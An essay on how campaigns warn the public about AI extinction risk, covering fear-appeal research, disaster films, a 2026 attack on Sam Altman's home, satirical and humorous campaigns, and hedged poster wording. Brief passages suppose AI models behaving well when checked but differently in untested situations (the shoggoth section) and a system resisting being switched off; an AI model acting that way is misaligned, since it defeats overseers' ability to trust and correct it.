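A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by showing a threat. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why such messages fail. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter, calls it the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today. In the model, a person responds to a frightening message in three steps:

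1. She judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat worries her, she judges efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that one can carry it out. Researchers call the first part response efficacy and the second self-efficacy.
3. If she thinks the response would work and that she can manage it, she acts against the danger. Otherwise she tries to get rid of the fear, for instance by denying the risk or avoiding the subject.

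Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the last step as a choice between controlling the danger and controlling the fear. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short summary for health communicators, warns that a fear appeal can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

Suppose a campaign prints two posters with the same headline, "Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone". The first poster has nothing below the headline. A commuter who believes it can hardly imagine a worse threat, but the poster doesn't tell her what she can do about it. The model predicts that she will tell herself that experts always exaggerate, or will avoid looking at the poster. If an interviewer asked her about it a week later, she might sound as if she had never believed it.

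The second poster also urges her to ask her representative for compulsory safety tests, and includes a code to scan. Scanning it takes a minute, so self-efficacy is not a problem. Response efficacy is harder to establish, because she has to believe that representatives pay attention to such messages, that enough of them would vote for the tests, and that the tests would catch a dangerous system. If she doubts any of these, the second poster is hardly more likely than the first to lead her to act.

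### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers compared people who saw a frightening message with others who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

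The effect was larger under some conditions than others:

| Condition | Average effect when met | Average effect otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The researchers recommended a single act, not a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The message stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.12 (neither stressed) |
| The message mentioned death (effects measured the same day) | 0.16 | 0.34 |

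Fear appeals also worked slightly better in samples with more women. The difference in the last row of the table, which might worry anyone designing a poster about extinction, isn't significant by the rule that Tannenbaum and colleagues use, because the margins of error overlap. Most rows compare different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain the gaps. Results also vary a lot from one experiment to another. When Wong and Cappella tried to frighten smokers, the message had no effect with weak efficacy information and an effect of 0.81 with strong information. A tetanus warning that Ordoñana and colleagues tested worked about equally well with or without an efficacy statement.

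In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones. A campaign that has already told people they could all die may therefore gain nothing from adding frightening imagery, such as a skull.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals backfired on average, even without an efficacy statement. This counts against ORAU's warning, at least as a general rule. Individual appeals can still fail, however. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, 52 smokers were much less likely to go for a recommended check-up if they had seen the more frightening message. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a vaccination study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

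The evidence is weakest on whether fear changes what people do. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, as Witte's model predicts. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference. The small number of behavioural tests may be why health organisations disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

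*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. It found that fear appeals had a stronger influence on intentions and behaviour when people read that the recommended action works. Reassuring people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. If this holds for AI, evidence that earlier messages changed a lawmaker's mind would be more persuasive than "it only takes two minutes". ControlAI could point to the British lawmakers who, it says, joined partly because of such messages. Team Human's examples of the ozone agreement and smallpox suggest that governments can cooperate against a global danger, but they don't show what a visitor's signature would contribute.

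### The case against fear in climate campaigns

Climate researchers have been more sceptical of using fear. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, in *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), report two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at engaging people personally. Images connected with people's everyday concerns engaged them more.

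This seems to contradict Tannenbaum and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. The fear-appeal experiments tested whether a frightening message works better than a milder one or none at all. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole examined whether frightening images engage people better than other kinds of image. A picture of a flooded city could engage viewers much more than no picture, but less than a picture of their own street.

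The researchers also measured different things. In a health experiment, people might report whether they intend to get a particular vaccine. Engagement with climate change is broader, and people have to stay engaged after learning that no single action solves the problem. Someone might sign a petition because a picture frightened her, then avoid the subject for a year. A fear-appeal researcher would count the signature as a success, but O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole would not count the year of avoidance as one.

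Even a very familiar image can put people off. *Engaging with climate change imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) uses the polar bear as a case study of how a symbol may engage some people and disengage others. Polar bears are instantly recognisable but live far from most people who see pictures of them. The Terminator has the same weakness as a symbol of AI risk, and it is also fictional.

### Two disaster films

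A film has far more time to frighten people than a poster. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows sudden climate change freezing much of the northern hemisphere. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans soon after its release and found that people who had seen it worried more about global warming, and were more inclined to act on it, than people who had not. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, because people choose which films to watch. National opinion barely moved, since most Americans hadn't seen the film.

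Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinema-goers about the same film. After seeing it, viewers were more concerned about climate change and many wanted to act, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They also had trouble separating the science from the fiction and didn't know what they could do. A campaign that measured only worry would have missed the drop in perceived likelihood. Both surveys took place within weeks of the film's release, so they can't show that the worry lasted.

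About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with influencing opinion and policy. Polls taken right after the broadcast found little change in people's views on nuclear policy. Viewers may have learned little from the film because they already thought a nuclear war would be horrific. rcc made a similar complaint about MIRI's film.

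President Reagan saw *The Day After* before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him, and that the United States had to do all it could to maintain a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. Many anti-nuclear campaigners thought the film showed the need for disarmament. Fear of AI could also lead people to support opposing policies. A frightened legislator might vote to ban superintelligence, or to increase funding so that her own country builds it first.

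### A harm that nobody can prevent alone

An AI catastrophe differs from most of the dangers in these experiments. About four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed concerned health, and researchers measured the effect within a day in a similar share. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. Fear worked about as well in those (0.24), but with so few, the true effect could be close to zero or well above the overall average.

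The larger difference is that a smoker can lower her own risk by quitting, whatever other smokers do, while signing a petition against superintelligence makes no one safer unless a great many others sign and governments respond. Response efficacy is therefore low for any one person, even if the campaign would succeed with enough support. A tiny experiment from 1965 offers a hint about how people respond to shared threats. Powell gave men messages that threatened the listener, his family or the nation. The threat to the family was persuasive (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener backfired (−0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so a campaign shouldn't rely on these results, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with messages about AI.

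AI campaigns that ask people to sign a petition or write to a legislator are asking for a single act, and fear appeals worked better for single acts. Campaigns can also address people's worry about acting alone, as MIRI does by making its march in Washington conditional on 100,000 pledges.

A campaign can honestly promise only so much about what people's actions will achieve. It can report how many lawmakers have joined and explain what a law would require, but telling people that their signatures will prevent extinction would mislead them, just as exaggerating the danger would.

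### Fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Campaigners who think catastrophe very likely are most at risk of encouraging it, because their view, stated candidly, sounds close to hopeless. MIRI has partly guarded against this. The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means that people can still decide not to build it, and the "Do Not Accept" website tells visitors that they can refuse.

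Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings about AI make people fatalistic. The nearest evidence is from Bigsby and Albarracín, who separated messages that didn't mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on the recommended action. They found that including such doubts did not significantly change the effect of a fear appeal, although some theorists expect doubts to make it backfire. But the doubts were fairly mild compared with being told that humanity will probably die and that no method exists to prevent it. In one of the experiments, for example, women read that self-examination was less effective at detecting breast cancer.

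Repetition may matter more than any single message. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes argues that years of apocalyptic stories about the climate have led people to feel guilty, deny the problem and disengage. Experiments that last an afternoon can't test the effect of years of exposure. If he is right, a frightening AI poster that works well in a trial could work badly in a city that has had such posters for five years.

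People can believe a warning and do nothing without being in denial or despair. A commuter might believe the poster, think a letter from her has almost no chance of affecting what AI companies do, and spend the evening with her children instead. In Witte's model she may seem to be managing her fear, but her decision could also be reasonable. A campaign that wants her to write needs a better argument that letters work, because frightening her more won't persuade her that they do.

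### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Fear could also lead someone to act in ways no campaign asked for. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old Texas man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and police arrested him there. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and other charges.

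The suspect seems to have feared extinction from AI. According to court filings, he warned in writing of "impending extinction", and prosecutors say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His public defender, Diamond Ward, agrees that he was worried about AI and says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Prosecutors call the alleged violence a targeted attack, but Ward attributes it to a mental health crisis, and in July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His parents also say he had recently become unwell. Altman suggested another influence, a critical profile of himself that The New Yorker had published that week, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). When the judge scheduled a preliminary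 hearing in July, no court had yet tested these explanations, and several could be true together.

PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had joined its public forum on Discord, a chat service, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that moderators warned him about that message. PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate protest group, both said that he had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence.

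Some people concerned about AI risk think the movement should still learn from the attack. Transformer argues that it may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a broad coalition that could turn their anxiety into political action. PauseAI likewise warns that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. This is plausible and fits Witte's model, in which a frightened person looks for a way to reduce the danger. But PauseAI offers such an outlet, so it has an interest in making this claim. The case also doesn't fit the argument well, because the suspect had been on PauseAI's forum for about two years.

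One attack isn't enough to show that a message caused it, because nobody knows what the suspect would have done if he had never read about extinction. Millions of people have come across the same warnings and attacked nobody. Someone in a mental health crisis may also seek out alarming ideas, in which case the crisis would explain both the reading and the violence. Hostility to Altman has other sources too. Transformer found that many of the people who applauded the attack online came from outside the AI safety movement, and compared them with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

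The lack of proof doesn't mean the warnings are harmless, however. If a message pushed one reader in ten million towards violence, an experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss the effect, but a post with an audience as large as Coxon's might reach several such readers. The fear-appeal studies can't rule this out because they measure average effects.

Campaigns can take precautions against violence without weakening their claims. They can keep executives' faces off posters about mass death, moderate their forums, and give frightened people something lawful to do. They can also explain that violence would not remove the danger, since an attack on one company's chief executive would not stop its competitors and would make a law or treaty harder to win.

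## Does humour make the risk look trivial?

A campaign can use humour instead of fear. Experiments suggest that people give a funny message less weight than a serious one. It is less clear whether humour also makes the danger seem smaller, and nobody appears to have tested this with warnings about AI.

Whether humour trivialises the risk probably depends largely on what the joke is about. If the designer of the station poster draws a robot apologising for the end of the world, the commuter laughs at the danger itself, so this joke seems the most likely to trivialise it. If he draws a captain selling lifeboat seats while steering towards an iceberg, she laughs at the person responsible, and the cartoon is funny only if the iceberg is real. If he uses rainbow letters for a plain sentence about AI killing everyone, the statement is serious and only the lettering is playful, so she has to guess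 whether he meant it.

### A month of videos in Berkeley

In July 2026 nearly 60 video makers moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, California, for a residency called "Plz Don't Kill Us". MIRI paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reported that residents lived there rent-free but had to leave if they didn't post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm each day. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

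The organisers were Aella, a writer and sex researcher, and Ronny Fernandez. Both are well known among rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong. Aella thought that the "nerds" who had been explaining AI risk didn't know how to talk to people. AI safety groups looking for influencers have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Berkeley residents also included an opera singer, a law student and a fashion influencer. The organisers kept telling the residents they didn't have to mention AI. The organisers hoped that some residents would become popular and later talk about AI to audiences who already trusted them.

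Fernandez had doubts about the plan. He argues in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, written under the name ratorthodox, that movements that spread public alarm have a poor record, so the people in them have a special duty to be reasonable. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April, he spent eight hours deciding whether to go ahead. He expected the videos to be less carefully argued than those of established AI safety groups. But he concluded that people ought to know if private companies are gambling with their lives, and that this simple argument should outweigh more elaborate ones against telling them. He also promised rules against misleading content and incitement to violence.

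The available results are mostly view counts. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, drew more than 6 million views with a video correcting misinformation about how much water data centres use. The video was about AI, but it could easily have left viewers less worried about AI. The most viewed video on the residency's own feed was a sketch about two friends and an ex-boyfriend. Most residents had no viral video. Avalon Warren came closer to the organisers' idea of success. She has more than 1.3 million followers and used to post mainly about hair, make-up and fashion, but in July she posted about the attack on Hugging Face. The organisers had not completed a full review when Transformer published its report, and nobody appears to have asked viewers what they learned.

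### Comic Sans against white-on-black

The residency's website has animated rainbow text in Comic Sans, a typeface that imitates comic-book lettering, over floating sparkles. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in San Francisco for people who make videos about AI safety, uses plain white letters on black, which reminded Transformer's reporter of an OpenAI product announcement. The residency's name sounds like a text message from a hostage, whereas a listing for the Frame Fellowship invites "storytellers shaping how the world understands AI’s risks and future".

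CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI and was a mentor at the residency, thinks that AI safety advocates are too close to Silicon Valley. CJ believes that the people who warn that AI might kill everybody also use it most, and that the public distrusts them as it distrusts the companies. Wyn, a resident, compared many advocates to Mark Zuckerberg, whom people don't believe because "he talks like a robot". If this is right, some people will dismiss a warning that looks like an AI company's advertisement before they read it.

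The explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by showing people the same warning in both styles. The two websites are also poor evidence of how the public reacts to either style, because they exist mainly to recruit video makers. A TikTok user who watched one of the videos would probably never see the Comic Sans website. The rainbow design may have attracted funnier applicants without affecting how anyone else sees the risk.

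Frame's own results don't settle which style is better. Its founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first 11 fellows produced more than 260 pieces and drew an estimated 7 million views between January and March 2026. NessAiver's video alone drew nearly as many views. The totals measure different things, because Frame selected its fellows to talk about AI safety, while the Berkeley residents could post about anything. Frame chose another 14 creators for its second group, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

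The Berkeley organisers also used humour in the application form, which asked whether applicants would rather have sex with a living cow or a dead one, and why. One organiser said the question let people who would dislike the atmosphere rule themselves out. Fernandez found the question reassuring because it made clear that two eccentric people were running the programme and that it was not for sale to an AI company.

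Outsiders mostly noticed the cow question. In Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*, the reporter called the project an "AI doom hype house" and described online commenters who suspected a cult or even sex trafficking, partly because the residency was free and came with a $2,000 stipend. The article covers the organisers at length but includes almost nothing about why they think AI is dangerous. The investor Marc Andreessen reposted the application link and called the core of the movement a "Berkeley lifestyle grift". The cow question drew attention to the project, but a newcomer who followed the controversy would have learned more about Aella than about superintelligence.

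The name is more useful, since anyone who reads "Plz Don't Kill Us" learns that somebody fears being killed, but not by whom. A newcomer could think the plea is addressed to AI companies, to the AI or to nobody in particular, and the jokey spelling "plz" may discourage her from finding out.

### A company that wants to get rid of humans

Replacement.AI is a fictional company that satirises the people who build and sell AI. Its billboards appeared in New York's Times Square in September 2025 and then in San Francisco. One advertised an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, "romances her" and makes deepfakes of her, all of it legal. Another thanked artists for "donating your life's work to our AI", according to SFist's *Fake Satirical Startup Replacement.AI Puts Up Haunting Billboards In SF's Castro, NYC* (2025). The company's website says humans are no longer necessary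 and calls them "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy."

The satirists argue that AI companies already intend to replace people and avoid saying so only out of politeness. To support this, they mix the invented slogans with real quotations from well-known people in the industry (Hoodline, 2025). The quotations are the most serious part of the joke, because they show that the satirists haven't made everything up. But visitors have to work out which quotations are real, and anyone who guesses wrong will believe something false about a real person. MIRI created a similar problem when it wrote its own prediction into a contract in the companies' voice.

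A passer-by also has good reason to think that the company is real. In 2024 a real start-up, Artisan, put up advertisements in San Francisco with slogans such as "Hire Artisans, not humans" and a promise that its software won't complain about work-life balance, according to PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’* (2024). Its chief executive said that the best-known slogan, "Stop hiring humans", was "mostly just for attention", and the company was looking for 22 more employees at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. San Franciscans had therefore already seen a real company say outrageous things partly as a joke before the fake company said them as criticism.

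Some people apparently missed the satire. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* quotes a Reddit user who complained that "Nobody recognizes this is satire", although the reporter thought the website made it obvious. According to Landymore's *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*, the billboards stand out from San Francisco's other AI advertising because they are so frank about the industry's attitude to people. A commuter who takes a billboard for a real advertisement won't dismiss it as a joke, and her horror may be what the satirists want. Broke-Ass Stuart's *The AI Billboard Wars in San Francisco* reports that they hope to move people to act. But she would be angry at a company that doesn't exist, and may feel tricked when she finds out.

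The satirists don't make it easy for her to find out. When the television station KRON4 contacted the company, a spokesman calling himself Chase Hardin replied in character that "the punchline is obviously on humanity". He kept the joke going instead of telling viewers plainly what the campaign wanted.

The billboards are also mostly about children, artists and jobs. On the website, the company says of humans that "we're getting rid of them", which could mean making them redundant or killing them. Someone who already fears extinction will notice the second meaning, but a newcomer will probably think of the first and could enjoy the satire without learning that anyone expects AI to kill people.

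### The monster with a smiley face

Jokes that AI researchers make for one another are even harder for outsiders to follow. A cartoon that spread among people interested in AI soon after ChatGPT's release shows a huge shoggoth with many eyes wearing a small smiley-face mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. This one stands for a language model that has learned to imitate an enormous amount of text, and the mask stands for the further training that makes the model friendly and helpful.

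The cartoon illustrates a real argument. Companies train a model to behave well in the conversations they can check, but researchers don't fully understand the processes that produce this behaviour. A model could therefore be polite in ordinary use and behave quite differently in a situation its makers never tested. A user who finds a chatbot charming has learned something about its ordinary behaviour, which the cartoon shows as a mask, but perhaps not much about how it would behave in other situations.

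But drawing something unknown as a monster is misleading, because it suggests that the model has a true character, that this character is horrible and that the friendliness is a disguise. The argument doesn't depend on any of these claims, and the further training may change more of the model than a small mask implies. In Lovecraft's story the shoggoths were also servants that rebelled against their makers, so people who know the story may see a prediction of rebellion in a cartoon that is otherwise about training, just as people might in a picture of the Terminator.

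A newcomer would miss most of this. She would see something like an octopus holding a party decoration, and couldn't tell that the octopus is ChatGPT. The cartoon works well in a lecture, where the speaker can explain both parts and then say what is wrong with the monster. On the station platform, a caption would have to do the explaining, and it would be longer than the argument the cartoon replaces.

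Some jokes on placards have the same problem. At a protest in San Francisco in July 2026, Transformer's reporter saw posters that the Berkeley residents had made. One demanded "our glorious transhumanist future back". This is funny to people who know that many of those who fear superintelligence also hope technology will greatly extend human life and abilities. Anyone else might think the person holding it supports the AI companies. Another poster, "Even the CEOs will die", needs no inside knowledge. It mocks the people responsible while stating the danger literally, and it answers the natural objection that executives wouldn't build something that could kill them.

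### Why people discount a joke

Message discounting, which means treating a message as a joke and so giving its argument less weight, differs from trivialising the risk. A commuter who discounts a comedian's warning about AI may not change her mind at all. If the comedian trivialises the risk, she ends up less worried than the evidence warrants. Discounting wastes a campaign's money, whereas trivialising would make its audience harder to persuade next time.

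Researchers studied discounting in two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 212 students each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found a monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, read more closely and think of fewer objections, all of which should have made him more persuasive. But they also tended to discount his message more. These were only correlations, though they changed little when the researchers controlled for how strongly students already felt about the subject.

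The researchers had wanted to compare the monologues with serious versions, but found these very hard to write. In one monologue, Maher argues that gun policy should be based on the guns that existed when the Founding Fathers were alive, so Americans may carry muskets. Someone who proposed this seriously would sound foolish. Campaigners would have the same difficulty testing Replacement.AI, because its joke that humans are smelly has no serious equivalent.

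For the second experiment, the researchers adapted a routine in which Chris Rock criticises the profit motive in medical research. They wrote funny and serious versions, each with and without Rock's name, and gave each of 204 students one of the four. The students thought about the funny and serious versions in similar depth but discounted the funny ones more. Straight after reading, they found the funny versions no more persuasive than the serious ones, but a week later the funny versions had become more persuasive than they were at first.

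Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember an argument after they have forgotten why they dismissed it. An earlier analysis combined many studies of the effect, most of which used reasons for dismissal such as an untrustworthy source. It found that people became more persuaded over time when both the argument and the reason for dismissing it made a strong first impression. The gain was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for dismissing it only after the argument.

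If the same applies to humour about AI, a comedian would do better to explain why a system might resist being switched off and then make the jokes. The viewer could forget the jokes and remember the explanation. The name "Plz Don't Kill Us" contains no argument, so the viewer could remember only that some people in Berkeley were worried. A commuter hurrying past a comic poster also has little time or motivation to think about it, so the delayed gain may never come.

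Both comedians mocked policies and the people who benefit from them, so these experiments are the closest evidence on jokes about those responsible. A 2011 experiment on humour in entertainment about safer sex is more relevant to jokes about a danger. It found that comedy could make a health risk seem more trivial, which is worse for a campaign than discounting. But viewers of a comedy about sex already know the risk exists, whereas many people who see a joke about AI killing everyone have never heard the risk discussed seriously. They might be more easily misled, or simply puzzled.

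### Fear and humour about the climate

*Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018) randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or purely informative video about climate change, or an unrelated control video. Both the frightening and the funny video made people more willing to take part in climate activism than the control did, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky they thought climate change was. A campaign seeking signatures could therefore have used either, but the frightening video would have been better for helping people understand the size of the danger.

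Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar group of people. Neither video had the overall effects they had found the first time. The effect of humour again depended on age, with the funny video making climate change seem riskier only to people under 22. They suggest that changes in the public debate between the two experiments may partly explain the different results. Findings about AI messages could go out of date sooner, because the news about AI changes even faster.

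The result for people under 22 is relevant to a project like the Berkeley residency because short videos are popular with that age group. But it would be rash to rely on it, because the two experiments that found it used the same funny video, and the result may not hold for others.

In another experiment, on climate change and air pollution, parody strengthened people's belief in climate change and made it seem riskier. None of these climate studies found that humour reduced the perceived danger overall, which counts against the idea that joking about a serious subject always trivialises it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because almost everyone knows that scientists are serious about climate change, so a viewer can enjoy a parody without wondering whether the danger is part of the joke. Newcomers to AI risk first struggle to believe that the speaker means the warning literally, and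 a joke is normally a sign that the speaker doesn't.

No experiment in this group tested a serious statement in a playful setting. The closest cases are real campaigns, such as the Comic Sans website and the ControlAI collaborator's video title about a 17-second trick. Such a setting could in principle attract people without changing the argument. But viewers who click on a title that sounds like an advertisement may then be as suspicious of the video as they would be of an advertisement.

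### Is a larger audience worth it?

Even if people take a funny warning less seriously, a campaign may gain more from a larger audience than it loses. A doctoral study of humour in public-interest advertising concluded roughly this. People liked funnier advertisements more and found the ones they liked more persuasive, which could offset the humour's trivialising effect. The study recommended funny advertisements for their potential reach, without claiming that they persuade better.

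Suppose a serious video reaches 10,000 people and convinces one in 20, or 500 people, that the risk deserves attention. A comic video reaches 100,000 and convinces only one in 100, but that is still 1,000 people. If one in 50 of the comic video's viewers decides that the subject is silly, however, the campaign has gained 1,000 people and put off 2,000. Nobody knows the real proportions for AI, and view counts don't measure them.

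Fernandez thinks it is mostly fine to use looks or charm to get people to engage with an argument, but wrong to use them to make the argument seem better than it is. The Maher experiment suggests that humour can't easily do one without the other, since the students who laughed more also read more closely and raised fewer objections. A joke that gets people to consider an argument may therefore also make them less critical of it, which should concern anyone who shares Fernandez's view.

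He also considers the objection that sceptics judge a cause by the average quality of the arguments they have met, so many weak videos could do more harm than a few good ones could repair. He agrees that this makes sense but thinks it is too elaborate to outweigh the plain case for informing people. The objection doesn't seem very elaborate, though, since people commonly judge a movement by the supporters they come across. Becca, the opera singer at the residency, said that friends with no interest in AI react to the subject with an "automatic ick", and that she had felt it herself at the July protest. "This makes us very dunkable," she told Transformer, meaning easy to mock.

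CJ criticised the organisers for changing the tone while keeping control of the message. Fernandez said he would encourage a resident to make videos against taking extinction risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the residency's videos and never saw one. CJ also suspects that a programme without a moral argument, such as that billionaires are evil or that AI weakens traditional families, can reach only people who already agree with its founders. The reporter thinks that what most people resent is Silicon Valley interfering in their lives without their consent, and a funnier video wouldn't help much if its makers were angry about something different from its audience.

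## How can a poster, a clock or a scenario show uncertainty?

Even a serious warning can mislead people about how sure its authors are. Nobody knows whether anyone will build superintelligence soon or whether it would kill everyone. A poster can separate these questions in a dozen words, while a clock combines them into one reading. A dated scenario can explain both at length, but many people will remember only the date.

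### "Is close" or "may be close"?

In the summer of 2025, MIRI held a competition for advertisements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI's *IABIED*, it offered prizes of $1,000 for a billboard in San Francisco, a subway poster in Washington or New York, and anything else that proved useful, such as a T-shirt. In the discussion under *IABIED advertisement design competition* on LessWrong, one entrant posted a design whose three lines said, in effect, that superintelligence is close, that it will kill everyone, and that we must stop this. A MIRI staff member helping to choose the advertisements suggested writing "may be close" instead, because the book deliberately takes no strong position on dates.

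The entrant disliked the change. Advertisers rarely use words like "may" and "could". "Close" also seemed vague enough to be safe, since most people who have never thought about the subject would call 20 years close. The entrant also preferred "will kill everyone" to the "would" in the book's subtitle, because "would" might suggest that something else has to happen first, such as the AI becoming conscious. The last line already implied that people could still prevent superintelligence, since it asked them to stop it.

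The staff member replied that the public will assume that every claim in a short message is made with equal confidence, and will reject the whole message if one part turns out to be false. MIRI is much surer about what superintelligence would do than about when it will arrive. If an advertisement includes a date and the date passes, people will therefore stop believing even the part that MIRI is surest of. MIRI staff often say that, unless someone halts development, they would be "pretty surprised" if superintelligence took more than 20 years. But they say so when somebody asks, or when there is room to explain the uncertainty, which there isn't on a billboard.

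The entrant thought a warning without urgency was close to useless. Shops put deadlines on discounts because people who can act later usually don't act at all. The entrant would rather convince 20 people that the danger is both real and urgent than convince 100 people only that it is real. The staff member was inclined to accept that trade but doubted it was available in practice, because each extra claim makes the audience more likely to lose track of the argument.

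Neither offered evidence about how the public reacts to a failed date. A missed date wouldn't refute the risk itself, just as a smoker who turns 61 after his doctor said he'd be dead by 60 hasn't shown that smoking is safe, though he may say he has. The staff member's worry is reasonable, but it is a guess about psychology that MIRI could have tested. The two also disagreed less than their wording suggests. The entrant had written a German book about the risk, arguing that nobody can be sure superintelligence *won't* come soon, and the staff member wanted to stress that nobody knows when it will come. "Nobody knows how long we have" would suit them both, and it conveys urgency without giving a date.

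People who warn about AI disagree about how much to hedge. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts MIRI, which is blunt, with people who favour gradual measures and think cautious wording keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk. The essay notes that each side sincerely believes its own message and also happens to think it more persuasive.

Other commenters on the competition worried that people wouldn't take the advertisements literally. Some drafts included the line "This is not a metaphor". Commenters doubted that it would help, because anyone who had already read the title literally would wonder why the advertiser was denying that it was a metaphor. Another pointed out that people expect posters like these to advertise entertainment, and was uneasy about big red letters on a black background. Careful wording won't help much if the typeface makes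 commuters think they are looking at a film poster.

One commenter objected to the phrase "will kill everyone" because language models learn from such text and may come to behave as it describes. Others replied that prophecies are rarely self-fulfilling, and that AI companies could filter their training data more easily than everyone else could censor themselves.

### Two chances and their product

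Invented numbers make the dispute over "will" and "would" easier to follow. Suppose a campaign thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within 20 years and, if someone does, a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result. The 50% is a conditional probability, because it applies only if superintelligence is built. The chance that both happen is the joint probability, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. Out of 100 such futures, there are 40 in which no one builds superintelligence within the 20 years, 30 in which someone does and humanity survives, and 30 in which someone does and everyone dies as a result.

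| Wording | What it is about | Campaign's own figure | Confidence implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence is close" | Arrival | 60% | Near certainty |
| "Superintelligence may be close" | Arrival | 60% | A real possibility |
| "Superintelligence would kill everyone" | Extinction if it arrives | 50% | Near certainty |
| "Superintelligence could kill everyone" | Extinction if it arrives | 50% | A real possibility |
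| "Superintelligence is close and will kill everyone" | Both | 30% | Near certainty |
| "Superintelligence may be close and could kill everyone" | Both | 30% | A real possibility |

This campaign would exaggerate most by saying that superintelligence "is close and will kill everyone". The staff member seems only half right that softening the first line of the PowerPoint design would also soften the second, which depends on it. "May be close" expresses doubt about when superintelligence will arrive but not about whether it will, so "it will kill everyone" is still a flat prediction about something the commuter now expects sooner or later. The "if" in the book's title correctly puts the doubt on whether superintelligence will arrive at all.

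The staff member's advice to leave out the date works well for someone with MIRI's views. Suppose she is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if built, and 60% sure that it will arrive within 20 years. A poster that makes only the first claim has, by her estimate, a 95% chance of being right. Adding "within 20 years" lowers that to 57%. The advice helps the campaign with the 50% figure much less, because by its own estimate "would kill everyone" is as likely to be wrong as right. That campaign needs to say "could" whether or not it gives a date.

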